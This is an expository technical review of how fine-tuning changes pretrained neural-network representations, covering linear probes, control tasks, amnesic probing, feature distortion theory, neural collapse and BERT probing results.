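# What Fine-Tuning Removes from Pretrained Representations and What Probes Can Recover

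## Fine-tuning, probes and four ways knowledge can be lost

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data. Almost every language model in public use has been fine-tuned. The general training gives a model its command of language and most of its factual knowledge, and fine-tuning then turns it into an assistant, a classifier or a coding tool. Afterwards, the model often fails at some things it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

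A wrong answer after fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that the network has lost the knowledge. Training may have erased it, or it may still be inside the network but no longer reach the output. If it is only cut off, a lost ability may be easy to restore, but dangerous knowledge that developers believe they have removed may also come back. The usual tool for telling these cases apart is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations.

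### How a language model learns

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, an algorithm starts with random weights and adjusts them over an enormous collection of text to give the actual next token a higher probability. The result is called a pretrained or base model. BERT, the 2018 Google model used in much of the early probing research, was trained on a variant of this task, filling in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) describes fine-tuning, the usual next step, as a few passes over a labelled dataset. One such dataset has 433,000 pairs of sentences, labelled for whether one sentence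 follows from the other.

That second stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers supply inputs with the answers they want, and training changes the weights so that the model imitates those answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a reward score (based on human preference, say, or an automatic check of a sum), and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

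Between input and output lies a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes, for each token, a list of numbers known as the hidden state, representation or activation. The base version of BERT uses 768 numbers per token, and larger models use several thousand. In the transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, every layer adds to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, with small simplifications, as

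new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

where attention brings in information from other tokens and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the state at one position. Only the final layer's state turns directly into a prediction. A middle layer can therefore hold information that never affects the answer.

### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe predicts some property from a hidden state *h* by the formula

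ŷ = g(Wh + b)

The probe learns the numbers *W* and *b* from labelled examples while the model stays frozen, and *g* converts the result into a prediction, such as a probability for each class.

A researcher wants to know whether the hidden states of a model that has learned English and French carry the grammatical number (singular or plural) of a French sentence's subject. In a simplified example where each hidden state has only two values, two sentences with plural subjects give (2, 1) and (3, 2), and two with singular subjects give (0, 1) and (−1, 2). A probe with W = (1, 0) and b = −1 subtracts one from the first value. The plurals score 1 and 2 and the singulars score −1 and −2, so classifying positive scores as plural and negative scores as singular gets all four right.

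Classifying all four training examples correctly means little, since a probe with thousands of coefficients can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred points. The probe should be judged by its accuracy on sentences it was not trained on. Suppose two new plurals give (2.5, 0) and (1.8, 3), and two new singulars give (0.5, 2) and (1.2, 1). The probe's scores are 1.5, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.2. The last score is positive, so the probe mislabels that singular as plural. Its held-out accuracy is therefore 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

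### Four depths of loss

Now developers fine-tune this model on English text only, and its French goes bad. At least four different things could have happened inside it.

The mildest form of loss is output forgetting alone. The model answers French questions in English, or in poor French, but its hidden states for French sentences have not changed. A fixed probe, meaning one that researchers fitted before fine-tuning and did not refit, still separates singular from plural. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found such a gap between hidden states and output. It sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three open models, using about 1,700 factual questions. For 9% of the questions, a linear probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. The study did not compare models before and after fine-tuning,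 so it does not show what caused the gap.

In the next, deeper kind of loss, the fixed probe fails but a refitted probe, which researchers train afresh with labels on the fine-tuned model's hidden states, works. Suppose fine-tuning has swapped the two numbers in the example. The plurals from the probe's training set are now (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the singulars are (1, 0) and (2, −1). The old probe outputs 0 and 1 for the plurals and the same for the singulars, so it can't tell them apart. A new probe that reads the second number classifies them all correctly. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives the same case for image classifiers, where shuffling the features that feed the old output layer makes measured forgetting total, though no information is lost. Some rearrangement of this kind is normal. Barez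 and colleagues note that a probe from one training checkpoint degrades on another because the two may arrange the same information differently. A fixed probe's failure is therefore poor evidence of erasure, but a refitted probe can miss a real loss because its new labels may teach it what the model has lost.

In representation forgetting, refitted probes fail too. Davari and colleagues define it as the accuracy of the best linear probe on the old task before the new training, minus the accuracy of the best linear probe on the same task afterwards. In the French example, no reasonable probe at any layer can now distinguish singular from plural.

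The word "reasonable" matters because information can be present but unusable. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that an encrypted document contains exactly as much information about its topic as the plain text, but a reader without the key cannot use it. A probe measures usable information, the part that a given class of readers can extract. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a property is absent, because it shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the chosen place. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) examined 70 relations, such as a place and its continent, in eleven language models. They found that a model can recall two relations equally well even when a linear probe can read only one of them from the hidden states.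 A model may therefore still state a fact that the probe misses, so the four depths do not always come in order.

Only retraining can reveal the deepest loss. The test trains two models on a small amount of French and compares how fast they improve. One is the fine-tuned model, and the other is a never-learned control with the same design, the same pretraining minus the French, and the same English fine-tuning. If the once-bilingual model improves faster, some of its French survived in the weights, even if no probe could find it. If the two improve at the same pace, the test has found no trace. The control is needed because any good English model will pick up some French quickly from shared names and related words. Davari and colleagues discuss "fast remembering", the recovery of an old task after a few examples, as valuable in its own right, but it is evidence of what survived only when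 compared with such a control.

The control is expensive because it requires a second pretraining run. Barez and colleagues say this cost is why researchers seldom vary the pretraining data at realistic scale. They cite a notable exception, a project that trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered text.

### Grammar in the sentence and facts in the weights

"Knowledge" here covers both properties of the input and stored facts, which studies often mix. Whether a subject is plural is a property of the input, and the model can work it out from the sentence. The capital of France is a stored fact. The word "France" does not contain "Paris", so a model can supply it only from its weights. Researchers usually write such facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris).

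Probing for stored facts requires a stricter test, using only entities that the probe never saw in training. A probe can almost certainly recognise the word "France" from the hidden state for "France". If its training examples include France with the label "Paris", it can memorise the pairing and answer correctly even on a model that encodes no geography.

This is difficult for capitals because each belongs to one country, and a classifier cannot output "Lima" if that label was missing from its training data. Mehri and Schütze avoid the problem by using relations in which many subjects share an answer, requiring at least four subjects per answer for fitting and one held back. Gekhman and colleagues train their probe on separate questions to judge whether a proposed answer is correct. A third approach is to probe for numbers. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark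 (2023) trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of their names.

Their study also shows how a probe can add knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose the model represents only which country a place belongs to. The probe can learn from its labels where each country lies, and will then put every French town in the middle of France. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training set. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did, which comes to 0.5 for random guesses. For the largest Llama-2 model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to get the held-out country's relative position right but its absolute position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak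 evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude.

Testing on new entities does not rule out every shortcut either. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, fitted a simple word-counting classifier to facts about one set of entities and tested it on others, with no language model involved. It got 24.6% of the facts right overall. It reached 62.0% on manufacturers, because names like "Chevrolet Impala" contain the answer, but only 0.3% on capitals and their inverse. Each relation therefore needs its own baseline for interpreting a factual probe's score.

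### Three checks on a probe

The control task is the standard guard against memorising. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a part-of-speech probe can score well by learning that "walk" is a verb, regardless of the word's role in the sentence. To measure how far such learning can go, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned one of 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. They then trained probes to predict the tags from the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model with an older design. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

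| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural probe is only a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and can learn nearly any labelling, which is why most later work prefers linear probes. Even the linear probe memorises a great deal. Controlling for memorisation can also reverse a ranking, as it did for ELMo, whose first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than its second but had lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The same reversal could occur between a model and its fine-tuned version if fine-tuning makes individual words easier or harder to recognise.

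High selectivity makes it unlikely that word-by-word memorising explains the score, but it is an imperfect measure of the probe alone. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that random tags remove ambiguity from the task, so a pure memoriser does best on it and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random tags drops substantially when the hidden states come from an untrained network, so the control also depends on the representation. Recent work designs controls to test for specific shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe might have predicted success from a state's position in the text alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main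 probes outperformed it.

To check whether the input and the probe alone could account for a result, researchers run the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights. This untrained baseline has learned nothing but still passes its input words along in scrambled form. Merchant and colleagues used shallow neural networks as probes and measured accuracy by F1, which runs to 100. On parts of speech, the probes scored 97.5 with pretrained BERT and about 84 with untrained BERT. On relations between entities, they scored 79.5 and about 39. The input and the probe therefore don't account for the whole result on either task.

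It also sets the floor for probe scores after forgetting. If fine-tuning wiped out everything BERT had learned about parts of speech, a refitted probe of this kind would still score about 84. The French example has the same serious flaw. Because "les" marks a plural and "le" a singular, a refitted probe would find grammatical number even in a network that had never learned French. A property that can be read from the words themselves is a poor test of loss. A better test would use a property on which the bilingual model clearly beats both an untrained network and an English-only one.

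Neither check touches the question of use. Information may sit in a hidden state as a leftover that no later layer reads, and after fine-tuning this is a live possibility. Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced, tests for it by deleting the information and watching the model's behaviour. A linear probe finds a direction *w* in the space of hidden states, and the researchers flatten every state along it:

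h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

They then fit another probe to what is left, delete its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common class. BERT predicted words with 94.1% accuracy before any deletion. Accuracy fell to 12.3% after deleting fine-grained parts of speech, compared with 56.5% after deleting the same number of random directions. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, yet deleting that information left word prediction at 94.2%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much deleting the property reduced word-prediction accuracy. A drop much larger than the one from random deletion is evidence that the model was using the information. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because Barez and colleagues caution that the model may have other ways to reach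 the same result.

The original deletion method was crude. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the six experiments, and this time random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the properties. The original method had needed 765 projections to remove fine-grained parts of speech from a space of 768 dimensions, so it can have left hardly anything. With LEACE, a more precise method that needed 45, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 71.0%, while random deletions of the same size barely reduced it. BERT therefore does use parts of speech to predict words, but much less than the original figure suggested.

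Deleting too little also misleads. Many studies remove only a single probe direction. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) did this in a range of small sequence models and then refitted the probe, which recovered its accuracy in every case he checked. To see why, suppose a hidden state stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second copy without loss. If the model's later layers also read the first copy, its performance collapses even though the information is still there. If they read the second, its performance doesn't change, even though the model depends on *y* completely. When Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, compared with less than 3% for random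 deletions of the same size.

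## Theory of what training on one task does to learned features

Training cannot erase the text of the prompt from a language model's hidden states, except with probability zero. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design behind nearly all current chatbots, by showing that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at their last token. A map in which no two inputs share an output is called injective.

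The theorem requires the network's components to be real-analytic functions of the weights, a strict form of smoothness that excludes functions with a sharp corner but allows common choices such as GELU. It also requires a finite vocabulary and prompt length, starting weights drawn from a continuous random distribution, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the weight settings that make any two prompts collide form a set of zero volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper, so random starting weights have probability zero of landing in it. A gradient step can stretch or bend a region of weight space but almost never flattens it, so training doesn't move the weights into a collision either. The proof allows any choice of training batches, so the result still holds when training switches from pretraining text to fine-tuning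 data.

Engineers can still build collisions, for example by giving two vocabulary items the same input vector. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in ordinary models and found none. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without error, trying candidate tokens at each position until the state matched. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets all the theorem's conditions, and that the remaining difficulty is recovering the text efficiently.

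Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that probes do not fail because information is missing. This is true of the prompt's text and whatever follows from it, but not of stored facts. Their theorem applies equally to an untrained network. Such a network's state for "The capital of France is" uniquely identifies the prompt, so a person could decode the prompt and answer "Paris", but only by already knowing the capital of France.

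### Information that a probe can use

Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an encrypted document, which scores as high on this measure as the plain text. A trained network likewise scores no higher than an untrained one.

Usable information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, fixes this by limiting the readers. Take a family V of readers, such as all linear probes, that assign probabilities to the labels of a property Y. Let H_V(Y | R) be the lowest average of −log₂(probability given to the correct label) that any reader in V can reach after seeing the representation R, and let H_V(Y) be the same without R. The usable information is the difference:

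I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

If V, the family of functions a probe can use, contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. A narrower family is a hypothesis about how the network stores the property. Further computation cannot increase mutual information about a property, but it can increase usable information, which is why a probe may do better on a deeper layer than on the raw input.

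Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the property y is their exclusive-or. This means that y is 1 for the states (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Knowing a alone leaves y at fifty-fifty, and so does knowing b alone. A linear probe can only add up separate contributions from a and b, and its best strategy under this measure is to give both labels a probability of one half. It starts with one bit of uncertainty and ends with one bit, so the usable information is zero. (A straight line can still put three of the four states on the correct side, so accuracy and usable information do not always agree.) A small neural network with two hidden units computes the property exactly:

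y = max(0, a + b) − 2 · max(0, a + b − 1)

For probes of that kind, the usable information is the full bit.

Fine-tuning could in principle turn the state (y, b) into (y XOR b, b). The information a refitted linear probe recovers about y would then fall from one bit to zero. By the usual definition this is representation forgetting, even though the change is reversible and a small nonlinear probe would still recover y.

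### How fine-tuning distorts features

Injectivity leaves room for a great deal of rearrangement. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked out what gradient descent does in a network simple enough to analyse:

f(x) = v · Bx

The matrix B converts the input x into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and the head v combines the features into a prediction. Pretraining supplies a good B. Developers then attach a new head with random or zero weights and train on data that cover only part of the input space. They can freeze B and train only the head, or train both, which is called full fine-tuning.

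Take two inputs and a single feature, with x₁ + x₂ as the correct output. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, b = (1, 1), so a head of v = 1 would be perfect. The new head starts at v = 0, and the only training example is x = (1, 0), whose correct output is 1. The prediction for it is vb₁, so the squared error is (vb₁ − 1)². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at these rates:

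dv/dt = 2(1 − vb₁)b₁

db₁/dt = 2(1 − vb₁)v

db₂/dt = 0

The last rate is zero because x₂ is zero in the training example. Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b₁ gives the same right-hand side, so v² and b₁² grow at the same speed. Their difference, v² − b₁², therefore stays at −1, its starting value. Training ends when vb₁ = 1, and substituting b₁ = 1/v gives v⁴ + v² − 1 = 0. The solution is v ≈ 0.786 and b₁ ≈ 1.272.

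The network now predicts the right answer for (1, 0), but for (0, 1) it predicts vb₂ = 0.786 instead of 1. Training the head alone would have ended at v = 1, which is correct for both inputs. Both methods reach zero training error, so we can't distinguish them by their error on the training data.

Refitting the head does not recover the correct outputs. The feature is now 1.272 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), and no single multiplier maps both values to the correct output of 1. The least-squares fit is v ≈ 0.868, which predicts 1.104 and 0.868. Adding an intercept would fit these two inputs by predicting 1 for every input, which is wrong for (0, 0). Nonlinear probes cannot recover the correct outputs either, because (1, 0) and (0, 1.272) now have the same feature value but different correct outputs.

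This loss is real, but it depends on the network having only one feature. With two features that are not multiples of each other, a refitted linear head could recover x₁ + x₂ exactly, however much fine-tuning had stretched them, though the old head would still give wrong answers. In a wide network, the same mechanism may therefore make the output and a fixed probe inaccurate while a refitted probe remains perfectly accurate.

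Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for many inputs and features. For a training example (x, y), the gradient with respect to B is 2(v · Bx − y)vxᵀ, so training does not change the features for input directions orthogonal to all the training inputs. The model can be accurate in those directions only if the head is close to the ideal head for the pretrained features. But the head starts far from that ideal, and a generalised form of the constant v² − b₁² means that the features change whenever the head does. By the time the head suits the unseen directions, the features for the training inputs have changed so much that the head is wrong for them. Stopping early does not help, because the model is wrong on some inputs at every point in training.

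The theorem puts a floor under the mean squared error L on data that extend beyond the training directions:

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here k is the number of features, w is the true relation between input and output, and σ is the smallest spread of the new data in any direction. The angle θ measures how far the pretrained features are from lying in the directions that training leaves out. The two quantities that matter most are φ, the mismatch between the starting head and the ideal one, and ε, the error in the pretrained features. Harm is no longer guaranteed if the head starts out ideal, which makes φ zero, or if the pretrained features are poor, which leaves less to damage.

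Kumar and colleagues found the predicted drop in accuracy on most of their shifted image datasets, but the changes in features matched the theory less closely. In one test, they fine-tuned a 50-layer image network to recognise animals using some types of each animal, then tested it on other types. The features moved by 0.0188 on average for images like the training ones and by 0.0167 for the others, whereas in the theory's linear model, features for entirely unseen directions do not move at all.

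### Protecting the old features

The role of φ suggests training the head first and everything else afterwards. In the example, the head then begins at v = 1, where the error is already zero, so no weights change. Kumar and colleagues prove that this works when the pretrained features are perfect, but have no such guarantee for imperfect ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, in a similar linear model, the features change less the longer the head is trained beforehand.

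Training the head first fails to protect old features in a network that has to learn something new. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a nonlinear network that starts with all but one of the features its new task requires. They measured distortion much as a refitted probe would, by refitting the output weights to the pretraining task after fine-tuning and recording the error. In an experiment with 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 training examples, training the head first distorted the old features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. The best head for the old features alone compensates for the missing one by weighting the others incorrectly. Once the missing feature begins to form, the head has to readjust, and the old features change as it does.

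Boursier and Flammarion nearly eliminated distortion by letting the output weights learn much faster than the layer below. The unused part of the network starts with very small weights, so its direction changes quickly, and in the limiting case it learns the new feature before the old ones move. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights also kept distortion low, but both methods needed more passes over the data. Every method except training the head alone reached almost zero training error, so a developer could not tell from training error alone which of them had damaged the old features.

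The damage also depends on how the network was initialized before pretraining. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) solves a still simpler linear network exactly and finds four regimes of fine-tuning, which differ in how well the network can reuse old features and learn new ones. The scale of the initial weights determines the regime. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers allow the network to both reuse old features and learn new ones.

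### Neural collapse

Feature distortion is a side effect of fitting a new head. Long training on a classification task also changes features more directly, by removing the differences between members of a class, so that images of a sitting cat and a running cat end up with nearly the same features. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2021) summarises it as the features in the layer before the output shrinking towards their class mean, while the class means become equally distant from one another.

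For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂, Galanti and colleagues measure collapse by comparing the spread within the classes with the distance between them:

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

Two classes that each have variance 1, with means 10 apart, have V = 0.01. Full collapse means V goes to zero.

If collapse were complete for every input, it would completely erase the differences between inputs with the same training label. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) consider a network trained only to separate ten classes of image into two groups of five, such as animals and objects. After full collapse, the network maps every image to one of two points. Any probe can then predict at most two of the ten classes correctly, so its accuracy cannot exceed 20%.

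Partial collapse, unlike full collapse, shrinks differences between representations without removing them. An ideal linear probe could recover a small difference by scaling it up. Real probes have limited precision and training data, and researchers usually penalise large coefficients, so a strongly shrunken difference may appear to be gone.

Collapse in real networks is less complete. Hui and colleagues trained several network architectures on five image datasets and found that the features of training images usually collapsed, but those of new images never did. To test transfer, they trained one network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and another to sort photographs into animals and objects, saving copies during training. When they trained each copy further on the finer classes, the more collapsed copies reached lower accuracy. Those copies had also trained for longer on the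 coarse task, so the experiment doesn't isolate collapse as the cause.

Galanti and colleagues found the opposite relation. They trained image networks on between 5 and 60 classes, froze the features, and fitted a linear classifier to a few examples of five classes that the network had never seen. As the number of original classes rose, the features of the new classes clustered more tightly and accuracy improved. They also derived a bound on the error of a classifier that picks the nearest class mean. With k new classes and n examples of each, it is

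error ≤ 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n)

For five classes with five examples each, V = 0.001 guarantees an error of at most 7.7%. At V = 0.01 the limit rises to 77%, barely below the 80% expected from random guessing. V was usually much larger for new classes than for the original ones.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. Hui and colleagues say features collapse on new data only if their spread goes to zero for a fixed amount of training data, whereas Galanti and colleagues also count a substantial decrease. The rest of the disagreement is about which distinctions the new task requires. In the odd-and-even experiment, telling a 3 from a 5 requires the variation within a class that training had been removing. A network that has learned to separate 60 kinds of object needs many different features, and a 61st kind will probably differ from the others in some of them. Collapse therefore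 hurts when the later task divides the old classes more finely, but can help when the task adds more classes of a similar kind. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) refines this for networks trained without labels. Their transfer depends on low variation along the directions that separate the classes, and features can stay spread out in all other directions.

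### The tunnel effect

Collapse also affects layers before the last. In a small preliminary experiment on 1,000 digits, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer least. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) attached a linear probe to every layer of deep image classifiers. In a 19-layer network trained on ten classes, the probes reached at least 95% of the network's final accuracy by the seventh layer. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, added little accuracy and compressed the features until the number of independent directions was close to the number of classes.

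This compression removes information that other tasks need. When Masarczyk and colleagues fitted probes for ten classes from a different dataset, accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and fell inside it. Training on fewer classes made the tunnel longer. Adding layers also made it longer, because the part of the network below the tunnel, which builds the features, stayed the same length. The compression appeared within the first 75 training steps, so it does not require the very long training in which researchers first observed neural collapse.

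Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how general the tunnel effect is with 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes. For datasets the networks weren't trained on, they compared probe accuracy at the second-to-last layer with accuracy at the best layer. 39 networks kept less than 80% of their best accuracy, and four lost almost none. The number of training classes mattered most for this measure. With the total held at 10,000 images, spreading them over 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding images per class changed little. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average share of accuracy retained from 64% to 78%. Among eight widely used networks pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, only the two ResNet-50 networks had a tunnel, and it was weak.

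The two groups also disagree about what the upper layers do when a network learns one task after another. Both trained a network on half of a dataset's classes and then on the other half, and swapped the upper layers between the two stages. They then retrained on the first task, once with the upper layers and once without them, to see how much accuracy returned. The table gives accuracy on the first task.

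| | Masarczyk and colleagues, 5 classes per task | Harun and colleagues, 50 classes per task, high resolution |
|---|---|---|
| After the first task | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Same network with the second stage's upper layers | 92.5% | 54.3% |
| After the second task | 50.8% | 20.4% |
| Retrained, with the first stage's upper layers | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| Retrained, without the upper layers | 74.4% | 52.5% |

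With five classes, the upper layers were interchangeable, and a refitted probe placed only at the top would have greatly overestimated the loss because it would have missed much of the information still in the lower layers. With 50 classes, the upper layers had learned something specific to the first task, and restoring them helped. The networks and image sizes also differed, so the number of classes may not fully explain the difference. Either way, a probe at a single layer is weak evidence that a network has forgotten something.

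### Why language models keep their variation

Predicting the next token is also classification, with tens of thousands of classes, but language models don't collapse in the same way. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) grouped hidden states from near the top of 14 base models by the token that came next. Collapse would make the states in each group nearly identical, but differences within groups accounted for 79% to 91% of all variance in 13 of the models and 69% in the other. This share did not change consistently with model size between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

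The reason is that the model needs the variation to choose between words. Suppose it has to choose between "he" and "she", and let q be the probability of "he". A weighted sum u · h of the numbers in the hidden state h determines q. If the right choice depends on context, q must vary from one context to another, and so must h. Abrahao proves that the variance D of the hidden states satisfies

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

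where q̄ is the average of q, I is the information that the context gives about the choice, and R is an upper limit on the length of u. If the two words are equally common and context almost always settles the choice, q̄ is 0.5 and I is close to 0.69 (in natural units), so D must be at least about 2.8/R². The proof covers choices between two words, and the version for larger groups is a conjecture. In 286 word pairs from four models, the variance along u was always above the floor, with a median of 21 times the required amount. The bound therefore explains why some variation must remain, but not how much there is.

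The floor applies only to distinctions that the training objective uses. If a language model is fine-tuned to label reviews as positive or negative, the floor no longer covers the distinction between "he" and "she", because the task doesn't require it. Fine-tuning on varied conversations still requires most such distinctions. Collapse also depends on the number of passes over the data. Hui and colleagues point out that collapse isn't expected in a model trained for less than one pass, as many large language models are in pretraining, because the model never fits its training set. Fine-tuning, however, often makes several passes over a much smaller dataset.

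### Which layers and which information go first

Together, these theories predict that the upper layers lose information about other tasks first, and that the losses are worst when the new task has few labels. Fine-tuning should weaken distinctions more if they don't help predict the new labels. Information can stop being linearly readable while the prompt's text is still fully recoverable, so a nonlinear probe, or a linear probe at a middle layer, should often succeed where a linear probe at the top layer fails.

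Feature distortion should be strongest when developers add a new, untrained head, as when turning BERT into a classifier. Chat models keep their output layer from pretraining, which already suits the features, so φ starts small and the minimum harm guaranteed by Kumar and colleagues' theorem is little or none. The theorem also assumes that some input directions never occur in training. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has only 4,096 independent directions, which a few pages of text could cover, so in a language model the contrast is between common and rare directions. Real training also takes finite, noisy steps, and noise alone can make representations drift.

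Skip connections are another difference. Each transformer layer adds its output to the existing state, so information can pass through layers that no longer use it. Masarczyk and colleagues found shorter tunnels in image networks with skip connections, though they did not establish that the connections were the cause.

None of the theorems covers stored facts directly, but the linear model suggests roughly what to expect. Suppose B maps an input direction for "France" to a feature for "Paris". If nothing in the fine-tuning data has a component along the "France" direction, the gradient does not change that mapping. The head may still change so that it no longer maps the feature to the right answer. The model would then answer wrongly even though the fact is intact, and refitting the head would restore the correct answer. In a real language model, "France" and "Spain" have similar representations,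 so training on one will also change the other. Facts close to the fine-tuning data are therefore the most likely to be lost, while wrong answers about unrelated facts are more likely to come from changes in how later layers use their representations.

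## Probing language encoders before and after fine-tuning

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers mainly used encoders to study how fine-tuning changes representations. An encoder reads a whole text at once and computes a hidden state for every token, and people use it more to classify or label text than to write it. BERT is the best-known example, and RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and XLNet are later relatives with different pretraining. To fine-tune an encoder, developers usually add a new output layer and train the whole network on a labelled task, often one from GLUE, a standard collection of English tasks. In theory, this should heavily distort the pretrained representations, because the new layer starts untrained and the task has few labelled examples.

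Two results seem to contradict each other. Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning BERT does not cause catastrophic forgetting of linguistic features. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned the same kind of model and found that a linear probe's accuracy on word order fell from 83% to 54%, where guessing gives about 50%. Both studies refitted their probes after fine-tuning, and both tested properties of the input sentence rather than stored facts.

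### Eight properties after three kinds of fine-tuning

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on three tasks. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In SQuAD, it finds the stretch of text that answers a question, and in dependency parsing, it identifies the word that each word in a sentence depends on. They then froze each model and trained new probes for eight properties. The table gives the pretrained model's F1 scores and the changes in points after fine-tuning.

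| Property | Pretrained | Untrained network | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.53 | −13.61 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Phrase types | 84.35 | −12.88 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Grammatical relations | 95.45 | −18.19 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Entity types | 96.19 | −9.97 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 92.87 | −15.04 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
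| Coreference (whether two phrases mean the same thing) | 95.72 | −6.15 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
| Finer attributes of semantic roles | 84.61 | −12.21 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 |
| Relations between entities | 79.50 | −40.53 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

Thirteen of the 24 changes are no larger than 0.7 points, which is how much the scores varied between fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model. The largest drops, for semantic roles after fine-tuning on SQuAD and for coreference after fine-tuning on parsing, are only about a fifth of what pretraining had added, measured as the gap between the pretrained and untrained networks. Fine-tuning on parsing improved the phrase-type score, as expected, since parsing trains the model on sentence structure.

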